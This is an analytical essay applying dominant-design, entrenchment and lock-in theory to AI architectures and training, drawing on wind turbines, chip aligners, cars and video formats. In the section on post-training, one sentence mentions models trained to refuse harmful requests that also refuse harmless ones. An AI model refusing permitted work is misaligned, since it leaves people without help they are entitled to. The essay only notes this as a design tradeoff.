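The 3 percent figure for rotors describes what later inventors built on, and doesn't measure how many engineers were still working on rotors. Because the weights were calculated looking back from 2009, a patent on an unusual rotor that nobody followed up would count for very little, however much work went into it. Huenteler and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the patents available at successive dates. They found that the main line of invention kept changing until about 1990 and then stabilised, and that the important rotor patents stabilised at the same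 time.

They also chose a favourable case, because they wanted a product with steady demand that had developed mainly along one line, and wind turbines met both conditions. The product's definition also guaranteed some stability. Their study covers only machines in which wind turns a rotor that drives a generator, which is the turbine's operational principle (the way its parts work together to do its job). They left out generators driven by kites because these work on another principle. If kites had replaced rotors, the study would have recorded a different product rather than a change in this one.

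### Cores that changed after all

In some industries, the dominant design didn't last long. Frenken and colleagues found that one design dominated aircraft only from 1933 to 1942, and another dominated motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949. If core changes almost always failed, we would expect dominance to last longer.

A design can lose its dominance because a better one replaces it, or because the market splits into groups with different needs. The first premise doesn't account for the second possibility. Suppose a new engine improves two functions and harms three. It will probably fail in a market where everyone wants much the same thing. But if some buyers care mainly about the two functions it improves, it can succeed with them while everyone else keeps the old engine. Racers, for example, may accept a motorcycle that is uncomfortable and expensive to run.

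Such niches were small in the wind industry. Of about 198 gigawatts installed worldwide by the end of 2010, small turbines accounted for 0.4 and offshore turbines for about 3. Nearly all the rest came from large turbines on land that were connected to the grid. This may be one reason the Danish rotor lasted so well, and it suggests that a core is less likely to be replaced when a product has one main use than when it has many.

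A claim that the upper level is stable can only be wrong if we name the level before looking at what happened. Otherwise, when a design disappears, we can describe it more generally until we reach something that has stayed the same. After the piston engine was replaced, for example, we could say that the engine was the stable part. A defender of the argument might likewise say that the real core of the aeroplane survived after 1942 because aeroplanes still had fixed wings, but we could defend the claim this way for almost any product.

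The premise that designers stop searching is also too strong. In the 1980s, the standard machines for printing circuit patterns onto silicon chips used visible light. Henderson and Clark report that researchers had developed versions using X-rays, ion beams and electron beams. None was in wide use in full-scale production by 1990. People kept looking for another core technology, but for a long time they had little success. This counts against the second premise but is what the first would lead us to expect.

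Designers can also return to a question they had left alone. Chip makers add small amounts of impurities to silicon, and in the 1950s and 1960s most did this by diffusion, which lets vaporised impurities soak in. They already knew about ion implantation, but its extra precision wasn't worth the trouble. Then products such as hand-held calculators needed small, low-power circuits, which made that precision worthwhile. Clark writes that this "re-opened" the choice in the late 1960s, and development effort moved to ion implantation.

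### When the parts stay and their links change

The chip-printing machines, called aligners, pose a different problem for the argument. An aligner shines light through a mask, a stencil of the circuit pattern, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. In the first commercial machines, the mask touched the wafer and could damage or contaminate it. Later machines held the mask a small distance away, which protected the wafer but let the light spread in the gap, making the pattern less sharp.

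Henderson and Clark interviewed more than a hundred people about the industry's development projects between 1962 and 1986. The basic ideas behind the components stayed the same throughout: a source of visible light, a lens or other device to focus the image, a system to align the mask, and a mechanism to hold everything in place. Performance improved greatly. The first aligners could print features of about 15 to 20 microns, and some modern ones could print features smaller than half a micron. In four waves of architectural innovation, engineers kept the basic ideas but changed how the components worked together, and each wave put a new entrant at the head of the industry.

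This is nearly the reverse of what the argument predicts, because the arrangement of the whole changed while the ideas behind the parts stayed the same. But the aligner's history also fits the argument at another level, because the principle of passing light through a mask stayed the same while the details of every component kept improving. Stability and change seem to have alternated down the hierarchy, from the principle to the arrangement to the ideas behind the components to their details, rather than dividing it into a stable top and a changing bottom.

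Henderson and Clark explain why established firms were slow to see such changes coming. A fan company might have one group for motors and another for blades, which meet every week. This arrangement reflects what the company has learned about how motors and blades affect each other, and nobody needs to think about the arrangement while the design is stable. If a new kind of fan makes the motor interact with the housing instead, the two groups will keep meeting and may discuss the wrong things. So engineers may stop questioning a design because the company's routines no longer prompt them to, even if a change would succeed.

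In the mid-1970s, competitors began selling copiers that were smaller and more reliable than those of Xerox, which had invented the core technologies. The new copiers required little new science, but Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive model and lost half its market share in that time.

### How changes below reach the top

A change in one component can lead to a change in how the whole is arranged. In the 1970s car makers began to use a stronger steel that allowed thinner and lighter body panels. One company used the usual methods to design a bonnet from this steel, and in tests the bonnet shook with the engine's vibrations. Its engineers then discovered that nobody quite knew why the old methods had worked well with the old steel.

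In Simon's terms, the bonnet and the engine had looked nearly decomposable only because every earlier bonnet had been heavy enough. An unwritten interface may hold only for the range of parts tried so far. The jet engine had similar effects on a larger scale. Established aircraft makers understood they had to learn about jets, but they did not see how much the engine's interactions with the rest of the plane would change. According to Henderson and Clark, this oversight helped Boeing become the industry's leader.

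Small changes can also add up by altering what buyers want. For years after the Model T appeared, Americans mostly wanted basic transport that was cheap, tough and easy to repair. In the 1920s car makers adopted closed steel bodies, and more of their customers lived in towns and had little mechanical skill. Comfort, a smooth ride and easy driving became much more important to buyers. Clark describes the new idea of a car as a "rolling living room". In a pleiotropy map, this shift would mean new columns, or more weight on columns that had hardly mattered before. Cars kept the petrol engine even though buyers' priorities had changed.

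Transistors eventually changed the list of parts as well as the parts themselves. Engineers at Bell Labs first thought of the transistor as a substitute for the vacuum tube, and companies used it in products such as hearing aids, where its small size was a great advantage. After engineers had more experience with it, they developed the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip and so turns what had been separate components into one.

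But changes at the lower level can also help keep the upper level in place. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, describes the "unexpectedly long old age" of optical lithography, the method that aligners use. Murmann and Frenken attribute the technology's long life to unexpected improvements in its components. If the lenses had stopped improving, chip makers would have had a stronger reason to switch to X-rays or electron beams.

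Clark gives a more general reason to expect this. As engineers learn more about a design's details, they can adjust those details to suit different customers and have less need for a different core. Each improvement also makes the existing design harder to beat. Small changes might therefore either protect an upper level or undermine it, depending largely on whether the new parts still fit the old links. A better lens in the same position protects the existing design, but a material that makes the bonnet shake creates pressure to change other parts of the car.

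### Does stability above cause change below?

At least two clear cases support the claim that an upper level can stay fixed while the level below changes rapidly. In American cars between 1902 and 1940, the fixed choice was the petrol engine, and in wind turbines after 1986, it was the Danish rotor. Exceptions such as aircraft and motorcycles show that this doesn't always happen.

The claim that stability above *causes* the change below is much stronger. It requires the parts to change more than they would have if the upper level had stayed open. Some support comes from a study of particle filters by Lee and Berente, cited by Huenteler and colleagues, in which patenting outside the core component increased after the core had a dominant design. Stability could plausibly have this effect because many firms can work on a part separately when they know that the rest of the product will stay the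 same, as the makers of equipment for System/360 did.

In the wind industry, the share of patents on power trains surged at about the time the rotor settled, but this timing alone does not support the causal claim. Shares must add up to 100 percent, so when the rotor's share collapsed, the share of something else had to rise, even if nobody did any more work on it than before. To support the claim, we would need to know that the amount of work on power trains increased, and that it increased because the rotor had settled.

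Car transmissions are harder to reconcile with the causal claim. The petrol engine had won by 1902, and Clark finds that the scientific and engineering principles behind semi-automatic transmissions were available by 1920 at the latest, but these transmissions only appeared in the 1930s. The petrol engine's win three decades earlier can't by itself explain that timing. Clark attributes the change to new customers who didn't want to struggle with a gearbox. Demand determined the timing, though a settled engine may also have been necessary, since there is little point in perfecting a gearbox for an engine that might disappear.

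Change in one part can also come from change in another. In 1733 John Kay invented the flying shuttle, which made weaving faster. Spinners then couldn't supply enough yarn, and between the 1750s and the 1770s inventors developed new spinning devices. These devices owed more to the disruption in weaving than to anything that had stayed the same. Economic historians have found many other cases in which an improvement in one place creates a bottleneck somewhere else.

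These rival explanations also make it risky to infer the state of the whole from its parts. Before petrol cars became standard, makers were also trying both steering wheels and tillers, and both wooden and metal bodies, so the parts were changing quickly while the core was still open. A product whose parts change every year may therefore have a settled upper level or an unsettled one, and we can only tell which by examining the upper level itself.

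## Where neural networks, gradient descent, transformers and the training pipeline sit in one hierarchy

We have to identify the upper level of an AI system before we can examine it. The four candidates are neural networks, gradient descent, the transformer, and pretraining followed by post-training. They are different kinds of thing, so they don't form a single ranking from broad to narrow.

A neural network is a kind of model, and a transformer is a kind of neural network. Gradient descent is a method of producing the model and is not part of the finished model, just as a lathe is not part of an engine. The training pipeline, pretraining followed by post-training, is a sequence of production steps.

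### Two hierarchies

*Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of the textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, describes a learning algorithm as a combination of separate parts: a model, a cost function, an optimisation algorithm and a dataset. Domingos (2012) uses three components: representation (the form of the learned result), evaluation (how to score it) and optimisation (how to search for a better one). In Domingos's terms, neural networks and transformers are representations, and gradient descent is a method of optimisation. The training pipeline isn't in either list because it runs several learning algorithms in sequence, each with its own data and evaluation.

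A model and its training form two hierarchies of inclusion, which match Simon's distinction between a blueprint and a recipe. The blueprint describes the transformer, which contains blocks made of attention and feed-forward layers. The recipe describes the training pipeline, which contains stages, each consisting of many small gradient descent updates.

Gradient descent is therefore near the bottom of the recipe, though people often call it one of the most fundamental choices in AI, which is also reasonable. Developers also use it for image classifiers and recommendation systems that aren't trained in two stages, so it could outlast the pipeline without being above it in any hierarchy of parts. Similarly, rivets are near the bottom of an aeroplane's hierarchy, but builders also use them in ships and bridges, so riveting could easily outlive the aeroplane.

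The blueprint also limits the choice of recipe. Domingos notes that discrete representations naturally go with combinatorial optimisation, and continuous representations with continuous optimisation. For example, a decision tree sorts cases by testing one feature at a time. It can't switch from testing a patient's age to testing her blood pressure in small steps, so that choice has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Gradient descent works on a neural network because the network's parameters can all change by small amounts. A developer who replaced neural networks with explicit rules would therefore usually have to replace gradient descent too, although Domingos adds that many learning systems have both discrete and continuous components.

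### What would make a future system a different class of thing

An aeroplane, a helicopter and a rocket can all carry a person into the air, but they have different operational principles. An aeroplane's engine pushes it forward, and its fixed wings turn that motion into lift. A helicopter's rotor provides both lift and thrust, so it can hover. A rocket stays up on thrust alone and carries its own oxygen, so it also works where there is no air.

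A jet airliner has the same operational principle as a propeller plane, because in both the engine pushes and the wings lift. At the level of the engine, though, the principle changed, because a piston engine turns a propeller, while a jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas. The result of the test can therefore differ from one level to another.

To use the test on a language model, we need to state the model's principle. A reasonable version is that a large network of adjustable numbers turns an input into a prediction, and that the model's abilities lie in numbers set by training rather than in hand-written rules. A program of hand-written rules would then belong to a different class, as would a system that stored millions of past conversations and answered by finding the most similar one. A network with a running memory instead of attention would stay in the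 class, as the jet airliner did.

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Paradigm*, argue that the transformer did bring a new principle, at the level of how a finished model computes its answers. In a simple older network, training fixes the weights, and every input then passes through the same weights. A transformer computes some of its weights afresh from the text in front of it. In an attention layer, the model turns each token into a list of numbers called a key, and turns the current token into another list called a query. The relevance scores are then:

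scores = Kq / √d

Here q is the query, K is a matrix with one key in each row, and d is the length of each list. K does the same job as a layer of weights, but its contents depend on the current text. Giunti and Garavaglia call this dynamic processing.

They don't claim a complete break with deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), and they acknowledge that earlier networks also generated weights as they ran. On their account, the transformer resembles the jet engine because its new principle is one level below the neural network as a whole. Even at that level, the class is hard to define. Mamba, a 2023 design that replaces attention with a running memory, also uses each token to compute some of the numbers that control what the memory keeps. If dynamic processing defines the class, Mamba may belong to it too, although most people describe Mamba as the transformer's rival.

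Giunti and Garavaglia illustrate dynamic processing with results from a Turing test, in which a judge talks with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human in 72.8 percent of 254 tests when a 187-word prompt gave it a personality and a writing style. With only a 21-word instruction to convince the judge, the figure was 35.5 percent of 141 tests. The prompt had a large effect, but the comparison doesn't show whether a network with fixed weights would have been less sensitive, because both prompts were given to the same model.

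The test gives a different result for production methods. A crankshaft works the same way in an engine whether the factory cast or forged it. Likewise, if someone found exactly the same parameters by trial and error, the model would give the same answers as one trained by gradient descent. A developer could therefore abandon gradient descent, or the two stages of training, without making a different class of product. The change might still matter a great deal, since another method might find parameters that gradient descent would miss.

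This reasoning fails if a system keeps learning while people use it, because learning is then part of how the product works. Google Research's Titans design is a step in that direction. According to the blog post *The Transformer Isn't Dead — Its Monopoly Is*, it has a memory module that learns as it reads and stores surprising events more persistently. The case for calling a future system a new class of thing would be stronger if it acquired most of its abilities this way than if it only had new layers.

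### Replacing one choice and keeping another

The table below shows which of the four choices people have replaced (rows) while keeping another (columns).

| Replaced | Neural network kept | Gradient descent kept | Transformer kept | Pretraining then post-training kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neural network** | – | Linear support vector machines | Impossible by definition | Partly: phrase-based translation systems |
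| **Gradient descent** | Video-game players trained by evolution strategies | – | Partly: transformers fine-tuned by evolution strategies | Partly: phrase-based translation systems |
| **Transformer** | Mamba | Mamba | – | Falcon Mamba |
| **Pretraining then post-training** | AlphaZero | AlexNet | The original transformer of 2017 | – |

A linear support vector machine separates two groups of cases with a flat boundary, which developers can fit by gradient descent. Developers of phrase-based translation systems, which were common in the 2000s, counted phrases in large collections of text and then tuned a small set of weights to improve the translations. These two stages look a little like pretraining and post-training, but the second taught the system far less than post-training does now.

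Evolution strategies try many random variations of a network's parameters and shift the parameters towards the variations that scored well. Researchers at OpenAI used them in 2017 to train networks that play video games. Others have since used them to post-train transformers, but those transformers were pretrained with gradient descent.

Falcon Mamba, a 2024 model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, has no attention layers but comes in a base version and an instruction-following version. AlphaZero learned chess and Go entirely from games against itself, and AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, learned directly from labelled pictures. Vaswani and colleagues trained the original transformer directly on translated sentences, so the transformer is older than its use in today's pipeline.

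It is harder to replace one choice while keeping the other three. Developers have done this with the transformer, in Mamba, and with the pipeline, in the original transformer. They can't do it with neural networks, because a transformer is a neural network. There is no well-known example of a transformer language model that went through both stages of training without gradient descent. Small experiments of this kind may exist, and the lack of a well-known example doesn't prove that it can't be done.

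The table shows only that one choice can be used without the other, and some examples are better evidence than others about whether a choice could be replaced in a leading model. Falcon Mamba is relevant because it does the same kind of job as a transformer language model. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) also reports that other architectures can match the transformer when they have equally large datasets and as many parameters. AlphaZero is weaker evidence about language models because chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can score its own practice games, which is much harder to do for a conversation.

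### A map for a language model

The illustrative map of components and functions below can show why some design choices in a language model might be harder to change than others. A mark means that a realistic change to the choice would probably alter the function directly and noticeably. The marks are based on judgement, not measurement. "Parallel training" is how well many chips can share the work of training, and "steerability" is how well users and developers can direct the model's behaviour.

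| Design choice | Quality per unit of training compute | Cost per word produced | Recall over long inputs | Parallel training | Stability of training | Steerability | Pleiotropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention or running memory | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | 4 |
| One feed-forward network or many experts | ● | ● | | ● | ● | | 4 |
| Tokeniser | ● | ● | ● | | | | 3 |
| Update rule | ● | | | | ● | | 2 |
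| Shared or separate keys | | ● | | | | | 1 |
| Position information | | | ● | | | | 1 |
| Activation function | ● | | | | | | 1 |
| Normalisation | | | | | ● | | 1 |
| Post-training method | | | | | | ● | 1 |

The reasons for the marks are as follows.

- **Attention or running memory.** Attention compares each token with the earlier ones, which takes more and more computation as texts get longer, both in training and in use. It keeps a separate record of every token, while a running memory of fixed size has to compress them. It also lets chips process all positions of a training text at once, which older networks with a running memory could not do.
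- **One feed-forward network or many experts.** In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The model can have more parameters for the same amount of computation, so quality can rise, or the cost per word can fall. But the chips have to pass tokens to one another to reach the right expert, and training can go wrong if most tokens go to the same few experts.
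- **Tokeniser.** This is the program that cuts text into tokens. If it makes longer tokens, the model needs fewer steps to read or write the same text, and more text fits into a given number of tokens.
- **Update rule.** There are many versions of gradient descent, which use the slopes in different ways to choose each step. A better rule reaches the same quality with less computation, and a bad one can make the error jump.
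- **Shared or separate keys.** If several attention heads share one set of stored keys and values (the information that attention retrieves), the model has less to store and reread for every word it produces.
- **Position information.** The way a model represents position affects how well it copes with texts longer than those it saw in training.
- **Activation function.** This is the simple curve that a feed-forward layer applies to its numbers. Some curves give slightly better predictions for the same computation.
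- **Normalisation.** Its purpose is to keep training stable.
- **Post-training method.** It teaches the model which instructions to follow and how to respond to them.

The mark for attention's cost is the easiest to check. Eight tokens need 64 comparisons where four need 16, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, puts the memory for stored keys and values at roughly 320 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters and an input of a million tokens. We can roughly reproduce this figure from the layout of Llama 3 70B, an open model. It has 80 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each made of 128 numbers at two bytes apiece:

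2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

A million tokens therefore take about 328 gigabytes. Llama 3's attention layers have 64 heads that share the 8 sets of keys and values. If each head had its own set, the total would be about 2.6 terabytes. Dubach also cites a proof that attention can't avoid quadratic growth in computation unless an important conjecture in complexity theory is false. The proof doesn't apply to designs that drop attention.

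If high pleiotropy makes a choice hard to change, the choices at the bottom of the table should have changed most since the early models. Raschka finds that GPT-2 (2019) is structurally very similar to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 in his comparison of model designs, which he updated in April 2026. The changes he lists are in position information, how attention heads share keys, and the activation function. All three have a pleiotropy of 1 in the map.

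But DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 are also mixture-of-experts models and GPT-2 is not, so developers changed a choice with a pleiotropy of 4. This may have been fairly easy because a layer of experts has the same kind of inputs and outputs as an ordinary feed-forward layer, so engineers could leave the attention layers alone. The choice affects many functions but has simple links to the other parts, so counting links would have been a better guide here than pleiotropy. The map was also drawn with hindsight, so its successes are less impressive.

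### How the ranking moves

Attention and experts are tied at the top of the map, but we can break the tie by splitting "recall over long inputs" into "finding exact details" and "the longest text the model can handle". The split is fair because a running memory can accept a longer text and still lose more of its details. The choice between attention and a running memory affects both new functions, so its pleiotropy rises to 5. The tokeniser and position information affect only the length, so they stay at 3 and 1. Attention is now the single most "core" choice, although the model hasn't changed.

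Post-training moves even more. It has a pleiotropy of 1 because the map has a single column for everything a user would call behaviour. A company that sells a chatbot might instead list following instructions, refusing harmful requests, admitting uncertainty, keeping a consistent tone and asking for missing information. Improving one of these can harm another, as when a model trained to refuse harmful requests also turns down harmless ones. With these five columns, post-training would have a pleiotropy of 5, ahead of attention's original 4. An engineer who trains models and a manager who sells them could therefore agree on how the model works but disagree about what is core.

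A broader design choice also looks at least as core as its parts, as with the car's engine and tyres, because it affects every function they affect. The transformer as a whole affects five of the six original functions, and "neural network", which is broader, must affect at least five. The map therefore can't rank neural networks, gradient descent, transformers and the training pipeline.

Researchers could replace some of the guesswork with ablations, experiments in which they remove or change one component and measure how performance changes. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) collected 935 ablations from 161 publications. Removing a component made the system worse in 68 percent of 568 cases, made little difference in 19 percent and improved it in 13 percent. Replacing one component with another made the system worse in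 72 percent of 154 cases.

These figures fit the idea that most changes to a working design fail, but the share of improvements is uncertain. A language model extracted 795 of the 935 results from the publications, and 15.3 percent of those 795 were improvements. The 140 results collected by hand included no improvements. Spiro attributes this difference to the manual collection covering only removals, while the extracted results also included substitutions. Researchers often publish ablations to show that each part of a new design is useful, which probably raises the share of harmful removals.

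The larger difficulty for a pleiotropy map is that each result in the collection measures a change in performance on a single scale, which shows how much a component matters but not how many functions it affects. To fill in the map properly, researchers would have to change one component at a time and measure all six functions after each change.

### Where others have placed the levels

Most work that applies dominant-design theory to AI is about other levels. In *The Emergence of Dominant Designs in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Xavier Ferràs-Hernández, Petra Nylund and Alexander Brem looked for a dominant design in technology, service and business model. They concluded that the dominant design would depend on business models as much as on technology, and that the dominant business model would include AI as a service, which customers rent over the internet.

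*Who will win the AI race for market domination?*, a research summary from the business school Esade, describes an industry of separate modules with no final dominant architecture. According to the University of Stuttgart's *New business standards in the age of AI* (2023), a few large platforms have enough computing power to deliver AI through the cloud. Other companies might then have "AI Inside", much as personal computers had "Intel Inside".

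Both summaries leave out how the models work and how developers train them. A customer who sends text to a cloud service and gets text back might not have to change anything if the provider replaced the transformer with Mamba. The service acts as an interface, so the industry could settle on a business model while the design of the AI model stayed open, or the other way round. Esade's question about who will win also concerns firms, and rival firms can share a dominant design, as Ford and General Motors did when both sold petrol cars.

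Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, divides AI computing into seven layers: physical hardware, links between chips, neural networks, context, agents, orchestrators and applications. An agent here is a model with memory, tools and the ability to act, and an orchestrator coordinates several agents. This scheme covers more than the map of a language model, but it is too coarse for choosing among our four candidates because it puts model architectures, learning mechanisms, pretraining and fine-tuning all in the neural network layer. It doesn't distinguish the parts of a model from the steps that produce it.

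Liang raises a useful question about what the product is. He compares a language model to an engine and points out that people want reliable transport rather than an engine. If the product is an agent, the whole language model is one subsystem, alongside memory stores and tools. Replacing the transformer would then be a change within that subsystem, like fitting new valves in a car's engine.

Other authors have picked different levels. Prytkova and Vannuccini (2022), in *On the basis of brain*, apply the idea to chips. They outline one future in which the industry splits into markets for specialised chips and another in which a new platform chip becomes the dominant design. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* refers to "dominant deep-learning designs", which is close to the level of neural networks in general. *Ten Hard Problems* treats pretraining followed by fine-tuning as the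 dominant training scheme, one that "very often" uses the transformer.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) identifies the transformer block as the uniform part. Developers cut text into pieces of words, pictures into patches, and sound into patches of a chart of its frequencies, then feed all three kinds of token into the same type of block. These papers may differ on whether AI has a dominant design simply because they describe different parts of it.

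The choice of level also affects measurements of how fast AI research moves from one big idea to the next. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) identify five eras of AI since 1943 and four epochs within the current one. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) follows research after AlexNet, after the transformer and after large language models, and finds that successive cycles reach their limits sooner. But AlexNet drew researchers to deep neural networks in general, the transformer is one kind of neural network, and a large language model is usually a transformer trained in a particular way. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from moving to narrower choices. Similarly, a historian who compared the contest between petrol, steam and electric cars with a later contest between types of engine valve might find a shorter cycle even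 if the car industry had not sped up.

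## Dominance, entrenchment and lock-in

Even after choosing a level, people can mean different things when they say that a design is here to stay. Dominance means that most systems share the design. Entrenchment means that so much depends on the design that it would be hard to replace. Lock-in means that developers will keep it because switching is difficult, even though something better exists. A design can also last because it is still the best one available.

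Some of these claims can be true when others are false. For example, everyone in France drives on the right, so that rule is completely dominant. It is also deeply entrenched, because cars, junctions and road signs all depend on it. But hardly anyone thinks driving on the left would be much better, so the French lose little or nothing by staying on the right.

### How to measure dominance

Murmann and Frenken allow several measures of dominance, all based on the share of products that use each design. The simplest is a threshold, such as 50 percent of the market. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares. If two designs have 90 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If four designs have 25 percent each, it is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The index is also the chance that two products picked at random have the same design.

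Entropy measures how hard it is to guess the design of a randomly chosen product. The formula is −Σ s log₂ s, where s is each design's share. Entropy is zero if there is only one design and rises with variety.

| Shares | Largest share | Herfindahl index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 90% | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 51% and 49% | 51% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 51%, and 49 rivals with 1% each | 51% | 0.265 | 3.75 |
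| Four designs with 25% each | 25% | 0.25 | 2.00 |

The threshold and entropy measures can disagree because entropy gives more weight to small rivals. A market with one design at 51 percent and 49 tiny rivals passes the threshold, but its entropy is almost twice that of a market with four equal designs. If one design had most of the AI market while researchers kept publishing experimental models of other kinds, AI would have a dominant design by the threshold but high variety by entropy.

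A design's share also depends on what we count. Suppose developers release ten models in a year. Nine have a new design, but the tenth is a transformer that answers 95 percent of people's questions. The transformer is then 10 percent of models but 95 percent of use. We can learn more about what researchers are trying by counting models and more about what people rely on by counting use, but we can't tell from either count why people chose the transformer.

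### What people build on an early choice

The philosopher William Wimsatt uses the term generative entrenchment for how much of a system depends on one of its parts, directly or through other parts. The idea comes from the study of development. An early step in an embryo's growth affects most of the later ones, so a mutation that alters it usually does more damage than one that alters a late step. Evolution therefore tends to preserve the early steps.

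We can measure a part's entrenchment by counting everything downstream of it, much as Baldwin and colleagues counted the components that a change to one file could affect. Wimsatt also considers the order in which things appear. An early choice has more time to acquire dependents, so it can become hard to change even if it was easy to change at first. *Generative entrenchment and an evolutionary developmental biology for culture* (Wimsatt, 2006) extends the idea to skills that people learn in sequence. For example, children learn to count in tens before they learn long multiplication. A child who knew no arithmetic could learn to count in twelves just as easily, but an adult who switched would have to relearn almost all the arithmetic they learned after counting.

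Entrenchment differs from pleiotropy because it includes things outside the product. The layout of a typewriter's keys affects typing speed and little else, so its pleiotropy is low. But QWERTY became entrenched because employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout, and schools taught it. In the 1980s, the Apple IIc had a switch that changed its keyboard to the rival Dvorak layout. Changing the machine then took almost no effort, but typists still had to retrain.

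Some costs also depend on what others do. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting railways use it. A company that converts alone can therefore lose traffic to and from connecting lines, even if moving the rails is cheap and every company would be better off if they all converted together.

### How a market can settle on the wrong technology

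*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes how this could happen even if every buyer chooses sensibly. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and half of them prefer A while half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns: they become more valuable as more people adopt them, for instance because makers learn from experience. Each buyer chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and then keeps it.

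Suppose A is worth 10 to its fans and 5 to B's fans, B is the reverse, and each earlier adopter adds 2 to a technology's value. If A gets three adopters ahead, its lead is worth 6 points. B's fans now value A at 11 against 10 for B, leaving out the points that both technologies have gained equally. They choose A, as does everyone who comes later, and the lead keeps growing. In general, A locks in when:

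n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of adopters, a_S and b_S are what A and B are worth to B's fans before anyone adopts either, and s is the value each adopter adds. In the example, the right-hand side is (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5, so a lead of three is enough.

Until one technology is three ahead, A's lead rises by one whenever an A fan arrives and falls by one whenever a B fan arrives, like a running score of coin tosses. Reaching that lead takes nine arrivals on average. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but A's chance rises to two in three if it is one ahead and five in six if it is two ahead. A few early buyers can therefore decide the outcome for everyone who follows, and knowing what all the buyers want isn't enough to predict the winner.

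Subsidies work only if they are early or large. A subsidy of 2 for each buyer of B would win back B's fans when A is three ahead, but it would have to be more than 41 when A is 23 ahead.

In this example, neither technology is better overall. Arthur gives another example in which all buyers are alike. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster with adoption and would overtake A if enough people chose it. Each buyer in turn chooses A, so B never gets those adopters.

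*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, describes several limits to this result. If both technologies stop improving after a while, they may share the market. The market also tends to split if a technology gets more expensive as it spreads, as hydroelectric power does when builders run out of good sites for dams. The paper adds that which technology is better can depend on which one people adopt. Steam cars might have become better than petrol cars if engineers had put as much effort into them, but it is hard to know.

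The model explains why new buyers join the majority but not why existing users stay, because it assumes that nobody switches. Arthur thinks lock-in more often happens when people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and users and other equipment adapt to it before those conditions change. His examples include the programming language Fortran and the narrow gauge of British railways. In these cases, the technology becomes entrenched first and locked in later, when something better appears.

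### When persistence is a mistake

In 1995 the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accepted that early choices have lasting effects but doubted that markets often get stuck with a choice that people could profitably change. They distinguished three degrees of path dependence, which is the influence of past choices on present ones:

- **First-degree:** An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, two video formats might be equally good, and chance might decide which one everyone uses.
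- **Second-degree:** The choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third-degree:** People could have known about a better outcome and had a workable way to reach it, but they didn't do so. The error was, or still is, remediable.

Liebowitz and Margolis count an error as a market failure only if it is remediable, and they treat switching costs as real costs. Suppose a new machine would save a factory $10 million over five years but cost $12 million to install. The factory should keep the old machine, even though the new one is better. If installation cost $4 million and the managers knew both figures, keeping the old machine would be a remediable error.

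They apply the same reasoning to Arthur's example in which B starts out worse but improves faster. If buyers know the payoffs, and everyone's payoff depends on the final number of adopters, they will choose B whenever they expect more than thirty adopters. If early buyers never get the later improvements, everyone would rather wait, and something else must explain why anyone buys first. If nobody knows that B will improve, choosing A is bad luck rather than a remediable error. A remediable error therefore requires someone to know that B is better but fail to profit from that knowledge. A company that owned B, for example, could sell it at a loss to the first buyers and recover the money from later ones.

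Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical evidence is the contest between two home video formats, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS. They say the two were technically very similar, except that VHS had a bigger cassette and could therefore record for longer. In four Consumer Reports reviews, VHS had the better picture twice, Betamax had it once, and one review found no difference. Many people believed that the worse format had won, and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a summary of the theory, still uses VHS as an example of an inferior winner.

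Betamax also had a long head start. Sony launched it in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The American company RCA began selling VHS recorders in the summer of 1977, with four hours of recording time, and VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months. By mid-1979, VHS led by more than two to one. Betamax had 12 percent of the world market in 1983, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

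This is good evidence that an early lead doesn't guarantee victory, but weaker evidence about how easily people abandon something they already use. The figures are for sales, and VHS could overtake Betamax by winning new customers without persuading any Betamax owners to switch. A design is much harder to displace if nearly everyone already owns it and rarely replaces it.

The keyboard example is more disputed. The economic historian Paul David repeated a claim that retraining a typist on Dvorak would pay for itself in ten days. If that were true, switching costs alone could hardly explain why QWERTY survived, because any large employer could have retrained its own typists and kept the gain. Liebowitz and Margolis say their research on the keyboard's history doesn't support the story that an inferior design won. *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 2013) recounts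 how claims of lock-in soon featured in antitrust cases, most famously the one against Microsoft.

A critic could object that almost anything that persists will look efficient under the remediability test if we count the expense of organising millions of people to switch together as an ordinary cost. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that the world need not be optimal, but that anyone who claims a market failure should name a workable improvement. This is a reasonable demand to make of someone who proposes a policy. For a forecast, however, a high switching cost counts as lock-in whether or not anyone has made a mistake, because it can keep a design in place for years.

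### Telling the cases apart in AI

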